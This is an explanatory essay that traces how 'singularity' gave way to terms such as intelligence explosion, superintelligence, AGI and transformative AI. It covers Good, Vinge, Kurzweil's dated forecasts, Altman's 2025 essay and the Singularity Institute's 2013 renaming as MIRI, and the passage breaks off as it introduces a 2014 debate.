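# From "singularity" to superintelligence, AGI and transformative AI: how the terms changed and what each one means

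## What "singularity" meant before other terms replaced it

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history caused by greater-than-human intelligence or runaway technical progress. Authors have never agreed on exactly what the term means. Until about 2012, people who worried about machines overtaking human intelligence usually called that prospect the singularity, but most of them have since switched to other terms.

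Four terms have replaced "singularity" in most uses. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI, quickly raising its ability far beyond the human level. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is AI of any design that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

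### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" came into the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, the mathematician who created much of game theory and did early work on computing. He died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. Together these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

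The whole remark is that one sentence, and later readers have read more into it than is there. It doesn't mention intelligent machines. It comes straight after von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science, so culture was probably part of the topic. Ulam doesn't make clear who chose the word. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. For example, 1/x has one at zero, where it goes to infinity. An *essential* singularity is worse, because near one a function of a complex variable comes close to practically every value, leaving no trend to follow. Both men knew the technical term, but we don't know whether they meant it technically.

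I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War, brought machines into the discussion. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby but spent only about a million of them on human forms, so the main difficulty should lie in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times as much, and one at the level of "the baby Newton and better" only slightly more again. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" at that stage, and defined "explosive" in a note as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

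The famous version of the argument came three years later, in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Almost every later writer on the subject quotes the few lines that contain it, including Bostrom (2014) in *Superintelligence*, a book that otherwise avoids the word "singularity". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that quotations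 tend to omit this condition.

"Unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can design a somewhat better machine starts a series of improvements that may not explode. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) stated a condition that Good left out, using the analogy of a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is *k*, one initial improvement yields a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements. With a *k* of 0.9, the total comes to ten and the improvements stop, while with a *k* of 1.1, the total keeps growing until it meets some physical limit. Even then, the speed of the growth depends on how long each improvement takes. A machine might therefore improve its successors without any explosion, so self-improvement and great speed need separate arguments.

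Good never used the word "singularity", according to Barrat. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, used it for smarter-than-human machines in an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. Vinge lists the piece in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". Danaylov (2012) reproduces the page in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* and treats the piece as the first use of the term in its modern sense.

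The text that made the idea widely known came ten years later, as a paper for a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways to get there:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
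- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- links between person and computer so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge argued for this speed by comparison with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such simulations much faster still would outpace humans as humans outpaced animals, and Vinge saw no reason they wouldn't produce even more intelligent minds in even less time.

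Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence but thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote. He distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is a human-equivalent mind running faster, from a strongly superhuman one, which would be a better kind of mind. He doubted that speed alone could produce the second kind. He suggested that a dog's mind run very fast through a thousand years of a dog's life might never reach a single human insight.

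Vinge picked the word because it implies a point past which prediction fails. In an interview that Elon University quotes, he said that after machines pass humans "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". He thought science-fiction writers had felt this first, as "an opaque wall across the future" that kept moving closer to the present. He was not entirely consistent, since the last pages of his 1993 essay describe the world after that point in some detail, with minds that communicate at very high bandwidth and pieces of ego that can be copied and merged.

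### Three senses and seven claims

By the 2000s people were using the word in at least three ways, which Yudkowsky sorted into schools. In the first, the singularity is accelerating change. Each advance in technology speeds up the next, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the near future. In the second, it is a barrier to prediction, or "event horizon", because nobody can work out what a mind much smarter than their own will do. In the third, it is Good's intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers adopted this third sense in *The Singularity*, and it is the one mostly discussed on the rationalist forum LessWrong, which has its own *Singularity* entry. The modest forms of the three ideas support one another, but the strong forms conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's smooth technology curves to 2099 is assuming both that the future is predictable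 after smarter-than-human AI arrives and that such AI will not change the pace.

Three senses are still too coarse for comparing the word with its replacements, because each sense contains several claims that could be true or false separately. Taken together, the authors who used the word were claiming up to seven things:

1. Greater-than-human intelligence arises.
2. It improves itself or its successors.
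3. Change is very fast.
4. People beforehand cannot foresee what follows.
5. Humans merge with machines.
6. Abundance follows.
7. The event has a date.

Ulam's sentence contains the third claim and something close to the fourth. Good and Vinge make many more of the seven claims, though neither asserts all of them outright. The column for Good combines his 1962 and 1965 essays.

| Claim | Good | Vinge |
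|---|---|---|
| 1. Greater-than-human intelligence | Yes | Yes, and the essence of the matter |
| 2. Self-improvement | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Great speed | Yes | Yes, perhaps "in the blink of an eye" |
| 4. Unpredictability | In part | Yes, and the reason for the name |
| 5. Human–machine merger | No | As one route, and as a hope |
| 6. Abundance | In part | Only as a best case |
| 7. A date | 1978; later, before 2000 | Between 2005 and 2030 |

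Some of these entries need explaining. On unpredictability, the quotation site organism.earth quotes Good's forecast that the explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way", and in the paper's abstract Good declines to guess what design principles the later machines will devise. In 1962, however, he made several specific predictions. He expected medicine to make great advances every month, but thought that the end of disease would bring overpopulation and that cheap robots would bring unemployment. The abundance he described was therefore partial, and the machines would have to propose remedies for the problems they had caused. He ultimately wanted a single such oracle, controlled by the United Nations. Enhanced humans appear in the essay only as a fallback. If machine intelligence hit a ceiling, the hope of an explosion would rest on "specially bred men and women", who would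 have no machine parts.

Vinge gives merger a larger place. He called it Intelligence Amplification and thought it very likely a much easier route to superhumanity than AI alone, since the hardest development problems are already solved in human brains. He proposed research that was practical at the time, such as admitting teams of a human and a computer to chess tournaments. He also proposed work on links into the brain, where even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to work through menus. He thought the worldwide Internet, treated as a combined human and machine tool, might bring on the singularity first. He had hoped to find this route safer but ended up unsure, partly because one of his readers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". In the most benign outcome he could picture, humans would become their own successors.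 In 1993 Vinge therefore saw merger as one possible cause of the singularity, but he did not predict that people in general would merge with machines.

Abundance is the weakest of the seven in Vinge's essay, where the phrase "golden age" occurs twice. The first use describes a future without the singularity, in which hardware stops improving, nothing ever wakes up, and people enjoy their riches at the end of progress. The second is in a list of "our most extravagant hopes", next to immortality. Between the two, Vinge names the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility and adds that it may not be the scariest.

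The writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. To avoid another moving deadline, Vinge gave fixed dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His forecast depended heavily on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He admitted that it could fail altogether if single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, in which case the machines of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power. Good's two dates have passed, and Vinge's range has four years left. The futurist Ray Kurzweil later made dated forecasts and the merger of humans with machines central to the singularity, but he did not originate either idea.

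### How to compare a newer term with the old word

Vinge was not attached to the name. He told the magazine Strange Horizons that "the singularity, or whatever you call it" would become a commonplace of technological and intellectual discussion. But changing the name can also change the claim. Comparing a newer term's definition with the list of seven claims shows which ones it keeps, which it drops, and what it adds.

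When Vinge borrowed "singularity" from Ulam, he kept the acceleration and the break in human affairs, added superhuman intelligence as the cause, and told his readers that he was adding it. When nobody points out an addition, people may accept it along with the word. For instance, a term that measures machines against paid workers adds a question about cost, though neither Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine nor Vinge's four routes involves wages.

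The terms also refer to different kinds of thing. "Intelligence explosion" refers to a process. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes explosions by their feedback loops, in which AI improves only software, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production. "AGI" and "superintelligence" refer to a kind of system, and "transformative AI" identifies systems by their effect. "Singularity" has been used for several kinds of thing. Ulam used it for a boundary in history. Vinge used it for an event and called the period afterwards the "Post-Human era", while Chalmers used it for the process of an intelligence explosion. In later popular use it could also mean the period after the event.

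The evidence needed to show that something has happened depends on whether the term for it names a system, a process, an effect or a period. Researchers can test a system in a laboratory, but they can detect a process only by measuring it over time. An effect has to appear in the economy or in how people live, and where a period begins is largely for historians to decide. A company might build a machine that outperforms people at every mental task but keep it switched off, so the system would exist without the effect. Many narrower programs might together remake an economy, producing the effect without AGI. In either case, two people who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether "it" had happened, if one meant a system and the other an effect.

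## How "the Singularity" became a dated era of merger and abundance

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave "singularity" the meaning that most people outside AI research now know in his bestselling books. He writes "the Singularity" with a capital letter and gives it an exact year. He also makes the merger of humans with machines central to it, whereas Vinge had treated merger as one of several routes.

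### A merger in 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as "a future period" in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He divided the history of the universe into six epochs, each of which stores and processes information in a new way. Atoms come first, followed by DNA, brains and technology. The Singularity begins with the fifth epoch, when technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe.

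The merger would work through nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with its neurons. Biological intelligence has a fixed capacity, while the machine part of a person's intelligence would at least double in power every year, so the machine part would eventually do most of the thinking. Kurzweil therefore expects people to become the superhuman intelligence themselves, and he insists that the result will still be a human civilisation. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he predicts that during the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, to virtual neurons in the cloud, which would make AI an extension of people rather than a competitor.

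Kurzweil thinks most people expect such changes far too late because they assume progress will continue at its present rate. In his model, the rate doubles every decade. If we count each decade at its final rate, the first decade of the 21st century is worth 20 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, the second is worth 40, and the tenth is worth 10,240. The total is about 20,000 years, the figure he gives. By the same count, the whole 20th century was worth about 20 years.

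Kurzweil predicts that an AI will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who exchange typed messages with it and with people will be unable to tell which is which. He predicts that the Singularity will follow in 2045. The sixteen-year gap is odd if Good was right, because a machine that matches human engineers can start work on its successor at once. Kurzweil accepts that machines will improve themselves. In a set of questions and answers about the 2005 book, he calls the merger "just the precursor" and says the Singularity comes when machines redesign themselves too quickly for unenhanced people to follow. But he took the year 2045 from a separate calculation about the price of computing.

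### How Kurzweil derives the date

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, pieced together the calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Each step of the calculation relies on its own assumption. The estimates of what brains can do also appear in the appendix to Kurzweil's book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*.

1. A human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. This assumes that a machine has to reproduce what each region of the brain does, without simulating every neuron.
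2. Ten billion brains perform 10²⁶ calculations per second. This assumes that humanity's intelligence is the sum of its members' calculations.
3. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, or perhaps 10²⁰ with specialised chips and spare capacity on other people's computers. This assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper after today's kind of chip reaches its limits.
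4. The world will by then spend $10¹² a year on computing, ten times as much as in 2005. That is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's new machines will add between 10²⁶ and 10²⁹ calculations per second, at least as many as all living people perform. This assumes that every computer counts, whatever its owner uses it for.
5. Machine calculations will be worth at least as much as the brain's. This assumes that engineers have worked out the software of human intelligence.
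6. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A year's new machines will then add 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. This assumes that growth in computing power per dollar itself speeds up.
7. A billionfold increase is profound enough to count as the Singularity. This assumes that smaller multiples are not.

The forecast depends mostly on growth between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. To go from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about thirteen years, the computing power a dollar buys must double thirty times, or roughly once every five months. In 2005 Kurzweil put the doubling time at about a year, but he expected it to shorten.

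Kurzweil's reason is a feedback between knowledge and computers. Knowledge, *W*, leads to better computers, which add to knowledge faster, so *W* grows at a rate proportional to itself, d*W*/d*t* = *cW*. That gives ordinary exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time. Kurzweil adds that a successful technology attracts more money and people. If these resources, *N*, also grow exponentially, the equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *cNW*, and the doubling time keeps shrinking. He calls this double exponential growth.

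Kurzweil's later figures don't show the doubling time shrinking. His 2024 book puts it at about sixteen months for computing power per dollar. It also reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the first book came out, which is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in about eighteen years, consistent with that rate. At that pace, thirty doublings take forty years, and the threshold in the sixth step moves from the mid-2040s to the early 2070s. Even if $1,000 buys the more generous 10²⁰ in the early 2030s, the threshold isn't reached until the late 2050s. The 2005 and 2024 doubling times don't cover exactly the same range of technologies, but the mid-2040s date depends on the doubling time shrinking, and it hasn't. Kurzweil nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule".

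Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, has stayed fixed while the threshold has become looser. In 2005, the threshold was that the machines produced in one year would have a billion times the power of all human brains. *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) reports it as people multiplying their own effective intelligence "a billion fold". In his 2024 book, people extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045.

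AI Impacts could find no reason for choosing a factor of a billion. If machines add as much computing power as all of humanity every year in the early 2030s, that alone might well transform the world. AI Impacts also points out a smaller error, which is that Kurzweil compares the machines produced in one year with all living brains, when he should count every machine still running. Correcting this changes the answer little if computers last only a few years. A more serious problem is that he never works out in years when the software will be ready, although he grants that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and argues that brain scanning is improving exponentially.

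### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has held up much better than his derivation of 2045 for the Singularity. When he first published the forecast in 1999, many observers thought no machine would ever pass a Turing test. As late as 2018, AI experts in one survey expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. The consensus on Metaculus, a forecasting website, ranged between the 2040s and the 2050s before falling to 2029 by May 2022. It later reached 2026, three years earlier than Kurzweil's forecast.

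By December 2026 the leading AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures open for decades. Kurzweil also foresaw that these abilities would be uneven. He expected that any machine able to pass for a person would already far exceed the best people in most fields, and would have to hide this to pass.

Whether Kurzweil is exactly right will depend on which version of his forecast one uses. He has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on a Turing test with unusually hard rules. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical book chapter about him and his movement, he has also said that an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. The models of late 2026 can't do that. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he also tied 2029 to the completed reverse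 engineering of the human brain.

AI developers trained artificial neural networks with many layers on very large amounts of data, and didn't need to reverse engineer the brain. Researchers had considered this approach in the 1960s, but the computing it required was too expensive. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil credits cheaper computing, noting that its price-performance improved about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016. He correctly predicted that falling computing costs would lead to capable AI, but was wrong about where the software would come from.

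His forecasts about nanotechnology and aging have been less accurate. In 2005 he wrote that nanotechnology-based devices would be able to make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials in the 2020s. No such device existed by late 2026. In 2009, the same critical chapter notes, he claimed that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. These misses matter for his 2045 forecast because the merger depends on nanobots in the brain, and much of the promised wealth depends on nanotechnology. AI progress is good evidence for greater-than-human intelligence, but it is little help in predicting whether people will merge with it.

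### Objections to the curve

Kurzweil supports his "law of accelerating returns" with two bodies of evidence. The weaker one, which critics have challenged more successfully, is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points fall near a straight line, with the gaps shrinking from two billion years to fourteen years as the events approach the present.

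*Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Kurzweil has mistaken how people remember history for how it happened. We know of many recent events but only a few distant ones. Suppose a historian lists one event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million and so on. Each gap is then nine-tenths of the time from the earlier event to the present, so the points form a straight line even if important events happened at a steady rate. A historian using the same method in 1500 would have drawn the same line, ending in 1500. The chapter adds that Kurzweil's biological milestones mostly lead to humans, as if humans were the goal of evolution, and that his technological ones leave out gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the germ theory of disease.

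Kurzweil had anticipated the charge that he chose his events selectively. He combined fifteen lists of key events, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and found the same trend. The physicist Theodore Modis then merged the lists into 28 clusters of events and found it too. Combining lists removes the quirks of individual compilers, but the milestone chart is still poor evidence of acceleration because all the compilers were looking back from roughly the same moment and so shared a bias.

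The record of computing power per dollar is much stronger, because it comes from actual machines and covers 1939 to 2023. Even *Singularity draft review* (2005), a hostile Crooked Timber blog post about the 2005 book, conceded that the appeal to Moore's law "seems worth taking seriously". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The dispute is over how long such growth can last. A population of bacteria grows exponentially until it runs out of food, and transistors are already close to the size of atoms. According to Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineering dean at Berkeley who sits on Intel's board, the cost per transistor has risen in the most recent generations of chips.

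Kurzweil replies that Moore's law is only one stage of a longer trend. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he says that "we had four paradigms before Moore's law", meaning four earlier kinds of computing hardware that each improved exponentially: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Integrated circuits followed, and he expects three-dimensional molecular circuits to come next. He accepts that physics sets some final limit, but puts it far above anything the Singularity requires. This is a fair answer to the objection that the trend must end when transistors stop shrinking. However, four past transitions don't guarantee a fifth, and nothing in the trend ensures that a new technology will arrive on time.

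The rising research effort behind Moore's law is a stronger objection to Kurzweil's forecast. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that economists at Stanford and MIT calculated that keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Kurzweil did predict that successful technologies would attract more resources, but he also expected those resources to speed up growth. Instead, the semiconductor industry kept to the same doubling every two years. This is direct evidence against the double exponential, and so against 2045, though not against continued growth at the old pace.

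Critics also ask how people could keep up with ever-faster change. Kurzweil answers that machines will take over the research when it becomes too fast for humans. If AI supplies most of the researchers, research effort could grow much faster than it did when firms had to hire people, and his steepening curve might appear after all. But the curve can continue past the limits of human researchers only if machines improve machines, as in Good's argument, so the curve gives no independent support for an intelligence explosion.

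### Three changes of meaning

Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period, while Vinge treated it as an event. But Kurzweil also calls it a "transforming event" on the same page, and his 2024 book goes back to "event". His epochs make the timing unclear too. In his 2005 book, the Singularity begins with the fifth epoch. In the 2024 book, passing the Turing test in 2029 brings people into the fifth epoch, which would start the Singularity sixteen years before his date of 2045. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* calls his version "more vaguely defined".

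People also began using the word to promise benefits rather than to warn about the limits of prediction. When people pressed Vinge about life after the singularity, he liked to answer, "Why do you think I called it the Singularity?" The futurists who took up his idea in California were more willing to describe it. The Extropians, a movement that Max More and Tom Morrow started in the late 1980s, hoped technology would let people overcome ageing and the limits of human intelligence. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* discusses a weaker form of unpredictability, a horizon that recedes as people advance, so that it needs no date and nobody ever crosses it.

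Kurzweil keeps the horizon metaphor but treats the horizon as much less of an obstacle. He found it "difficult, although not impossible" to see past it, and his 2005 book describes at length what lies there. He predicts that people will be able to live as long as they want, take on different bodies in virtual reality and reverse pollution with nanobots. In 2024 he explains that the metaphor expresses our inability to understand such a change "with our current level of intelligence", but that people will enhance their minds fast enough to adapt. Unpredictability is then a problem only for people who remain unenhanced, and his solution is to merge with machines. Both books discuss catastrophic risks, and the second warns that failure could threaten human survival. But he expects "enormous material abundance" on the way, and plans to overcome the frailty of human bodies after that.

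The third change is in the basis of the forecast. Good and Vinge expected self-improving machines to cause the break, and without such machines there would be no break. Kurzweil gets his date from a trend. A profile in the NZ Herald describes him holding up a graph with a single rising line, which showed how much computing power a dollar had bought over 85 years, and explaining that it showed why the Singularity was only twenty years away. Self-improvement remains part of his account, but he doesn't use it to set the year.

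An exponential trend also can't produce a break, because the curve, unlike 1/*x*, is finite everywhere and has the same shape at every point. Kurzweil admits that growth will stay finite and that the rupture is only how things will look to unenhanced people. But he still emphasizes the "knee of the curve", where he says growth becomes explosive. An exponential has no knee, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the knee, and in 2024 that the sharply steepening part had begun in the early 2020s.

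### Singularity University

In 2008 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who runs prize competitions for inventors, founded Singularity University in Silicon Valley. Funded by Google, the software firm Autodesk and other companies, it set out to help technologists and entrepreneurs with "a passion for solving humanity's grand challenges" exchange ideas and put new technologies to use. In their 2012 book *Abundance*, Diamandis and the writer Steven Kotler argued that technology would soon meet the basic needs of everyone on Earth.

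The courses had little to do with the end of the human era. *The Singularity Wars*, a short history posted on LessWrong, says the University taught and encouraged next-generation technology, "with a focus on helping humanity", and spent little time on the transformation that Kurzweil expected in the 2040s. Yudkowsky called this "technoyay". Graduates reportedly said "I was at Singularity last week", as others might say of Harvard. The University later bought the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, from Yudkowsky's institute.

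One reader of the history objected that the University does fit Kurzweil's sense of the word. The reader argued that if the Singularity is accelerating change up to the point where the world is transformed, then people who contribute to that acceleration are working on the Singularity. The objection is reasonable, and it shows how much the meaning had broadened, since almost any course on new technology would qualify, including one that never mentioned superhuman intelligence.

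### A singularity already under way

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the word another use in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He describes a transformation that feels almost ordinary to the people living through it. He writes that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, that wonders become routine, and that "the singularity happens bit by bit". Of the seven claims that earlier writers combined in the word, his essay differs from Kurzweil's books most on merger and the date.

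| Claim | Kurzweil | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Greater-than-human intelligence | Yes | Yes, and close |
| 2. Self-improvement | Yes | In "larval" form, with people still involved |
| 3. Great speed | Yes | Yes, but "manageable" |
| 4. Unpredictability | For unenhanced people | About details only |
| 5. Human–machine merger | Yes, and the essence of the matter | Slow, and a matter of choice |
| 6. Abundance | Yes | Yes, and the main promise |
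| 7. A date | 2045 | None for the whole; it has begun |

Altman is most careful about self-improvement. He says that existing tools help researchers build better AI, and distinguishes this from an AI that updates its own code without people. He then adds two physical loops, in which profits from AI pay for more data centres and robots might eventually build more robots, chip factories and data centres. Each could speed up progress enormously, and he imagines a decade of research taking a year or even a month. That pace would be hard to reconcile with the word "gentle" in the essay's title, but Altman trusts that people can adapt to almost anything, even while "whole classes of jobs" disappear. He offers the industrial revolution as a precedent, but people had generations to adapt to it.

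Altman qualifies his predictions of abundance much less. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and writes that with both and good governance "we can theoretically have anything else". Kurzweil thinks people must merge with machines to keep up, but Altman raises only the possibility that some will choose to "plug in", while most could live much as they do now.

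The meaning of "event horizon" in such an account is unclear. For Vinge and Kurzweil, it was a limit on what people could foresee, but Altman makes forecasts beyond his, for 2026, 2027 and the 2030s. In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) took it to be the point where AI begins to improve itself, and noted that people on social media disagreed strongly about whether that had happened. The phrase makes most sense as a point of no return. In physics, someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special while crossing its event horizon, but could never get back out. Altman's remark that the present is "much less weird than it seems like it should be" fits that picture well, but the essay gives no reason why the process could not be stopped.

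Altman also compares progress to a curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This describes exponential growth more accurately than Kurzweil's knee. It also means that no generation would ever notice a singularity, since the curve would look the same to all of them, including the subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago whom Altman imagines judging modern jobs. On this reading, "singularity" now means fast, continuing progress rather than a break in history.

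Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, went further in 2026 and declared that the singularity had begun. By Kurzweil's definition it had not, because people had not merged with machines or multiplied their intelligence, which he expected about nineteen years later. By Vinge's definition, the answer depends on whether the AI of 2026 counts as greater-than-human intelligence, which it does in some fields and not in others. In Altman's sense, the singularity had already begun in 2025.

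## Why AI risk researchers stopped saying "singularity"

Most researchers on AI risk had stopped using the word "singularity" about ten years before Altman and Musk announced, in 2025 and 2026, that the singularity had begun. In 2012 the best-known group in the field, which studied how to make a self-improving AI safe for people, still called itself the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky had started it in 2000. By the end of January 2013 it had sold its conference, its web address and its name. Its documents from those months contain both an intellectual reason and a business reason for the change, and it is not obvious how much each contributed.

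### A critique of the wrong theory

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, posted a request on LessWrong titled *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*. He wrote that a potential supporter had found the Institute's website and sent its short summary of the Institute's case to an AI researcher, to find out whether the mission was worth caring about. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves, apparently without reading the summary. The summary didn't mention accelerating change, and Muehlhauser described the Institute's researchers as mostly "Moore's Law agnostics".

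Muehlhauser blamed the success of Kurzweil's 2005 book for changing what people meant by "singularity". He wrote that the word had previously meant an intelligence explosion, the arrival of machine superintelligence, or an event horizon past which nobody can predict the future, but that since the book most people had taken it to mean accelerating change. A friend in Britain never used the word when he talked about AI risk, because the people he knew thought that kind of singularity was "a bit mental". Muehlhauser wondered how many capable people the Institute was losing this way.

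He had no figures, and the readers who replied disagreed. One knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the Institute out of hand because of its name. Another doubted that a better name would have persuaded such a person, since many of the Institute's premises seemed "more far fetched than singularity". A third thought the name also helped, because it attracted people interested in accelerating change, some of them very able and already comfortable with strange ideas about the far future.

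Keeping the word and explaining which singularity the Institute meant didn't work, and one reply gave a good reason why. To somebody who already associates the word with technology curves, an explanation of the different schools can sound like "internal doctrinal squabbling" among people obsessed with the curves, and so not worth looking into.

Muehlhauser suggested four new names, including the Center for AI Safety and A.I. Impacts Research. Other organisations later took the first name and a shorter version of the second. He wrote that the Institute would almost certainly keep its name for the next year, but that he wanted to start collecting and testing ideas.

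### The sale and the new name

The Institute changed its name much sooner than that because it sold the old one. On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit, the conference the Institute had run since 2006. The purchase included the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org, and the Institute agreed to continue under another name. The Institute wrote in its *December 2012 Newsletter* that the change was meant "to reduce brand confusion". It gave the same reason when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013.

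The explanation appears to be commercial. Two organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area had nearly the same name, and one paid the other to change its name. They could have done this without disagreeing about the singularity. The contract also explains the timing of the change, which Muehlhauser's complaint about Kurzweil doesn't.

But people confused the two organisations partly because "singularity" had come to mean different things. Muehlhauser said in the University's announcement that its meaning had "broadened" since 2000, when the Institute began work on self-improving AI. If the word had kept its older meaning, an organisation that taught entrepreneurs about new technology would have had little reason to use it, and there would have been no namesake to confuse with the Institute. Joshua Fox wrote more bluntly in *The Singularity Wars* that the two organisations had "almost nothing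 to do with each other except for the word", and concluded that it was "Time to stop using the word."

The Institute was also changing its plans. It had spent twelve years mainly building a movement, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes, and it now announced that it had done so "Well Enough to Pivot to Research". It put most of the money from the sale into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" of researchers who would work out how to give a very powerful AI goals that are good for people. Muehlhauser said he was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. A name that attracted people to conferences was less useful to an organisation with those plans, particularly if it put off the researchers it hoped to hire.

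The choice of the new name is weak evidence that the Institute wanted a more exact term. According to MIRI, researchers consulted in its market research said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organisation's work may change, so its name should be very general, and MIRI cited the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory as examples. The Institute could have named itself after the intelligence explosion if it had wanted precision, but it chose a name that doesn't commit it to any thesis. Fox thought the name perhaps too broad, since any AI research group could use it, but he liked it for reasons of reputation. "Artificial intelligence", which was also part of the Institute's full name, had been taboo in the software industry since funding collapsed around 1990, so the Institute had managed to "ditch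 two taboo words at once".

The new titles Muehlhauser gave his own writing are better evidence that ideas played a role. The Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, a short biography from his time at the Institute, lists a "Singularity FAQ" and "Facing The Singularity". He published the second as a book called *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser, 2013), and MIRI's website had an *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. In these titles he replaced "singularity" with "intelligence explosion", which was what he had always meant by it. He could choose these words more freely because the announced terms of the sale covered the Institute's brand and domain and did not mention books or FAQs.

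The sale forced the Institute to change its name when it did, but dissatisfaction with the word "singularity" came first, and the Institute moved further away from it than the contract required. Yudkowsky made a similar point on his personal website, writing that the word had a much narrower meaning when the Institute began and had since "acquired all sorts of unsavory connotations". He told readers to "forget the word", since his work also had little to do with Moore's law.

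### The argument against the word

In 2014 the case against the word "singularity" reached a wider public. An article in *Popular Science* had described the singularity as a matter of faith inspired by science fiction and named the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam as a sceptic. The journalist George Dvorsky, who thought the danger from advanced AI was real, challenged Naam to a debate. In the resulting piece, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Dvorsky and Naam came to agree about the word, though they still disagreed about AI.

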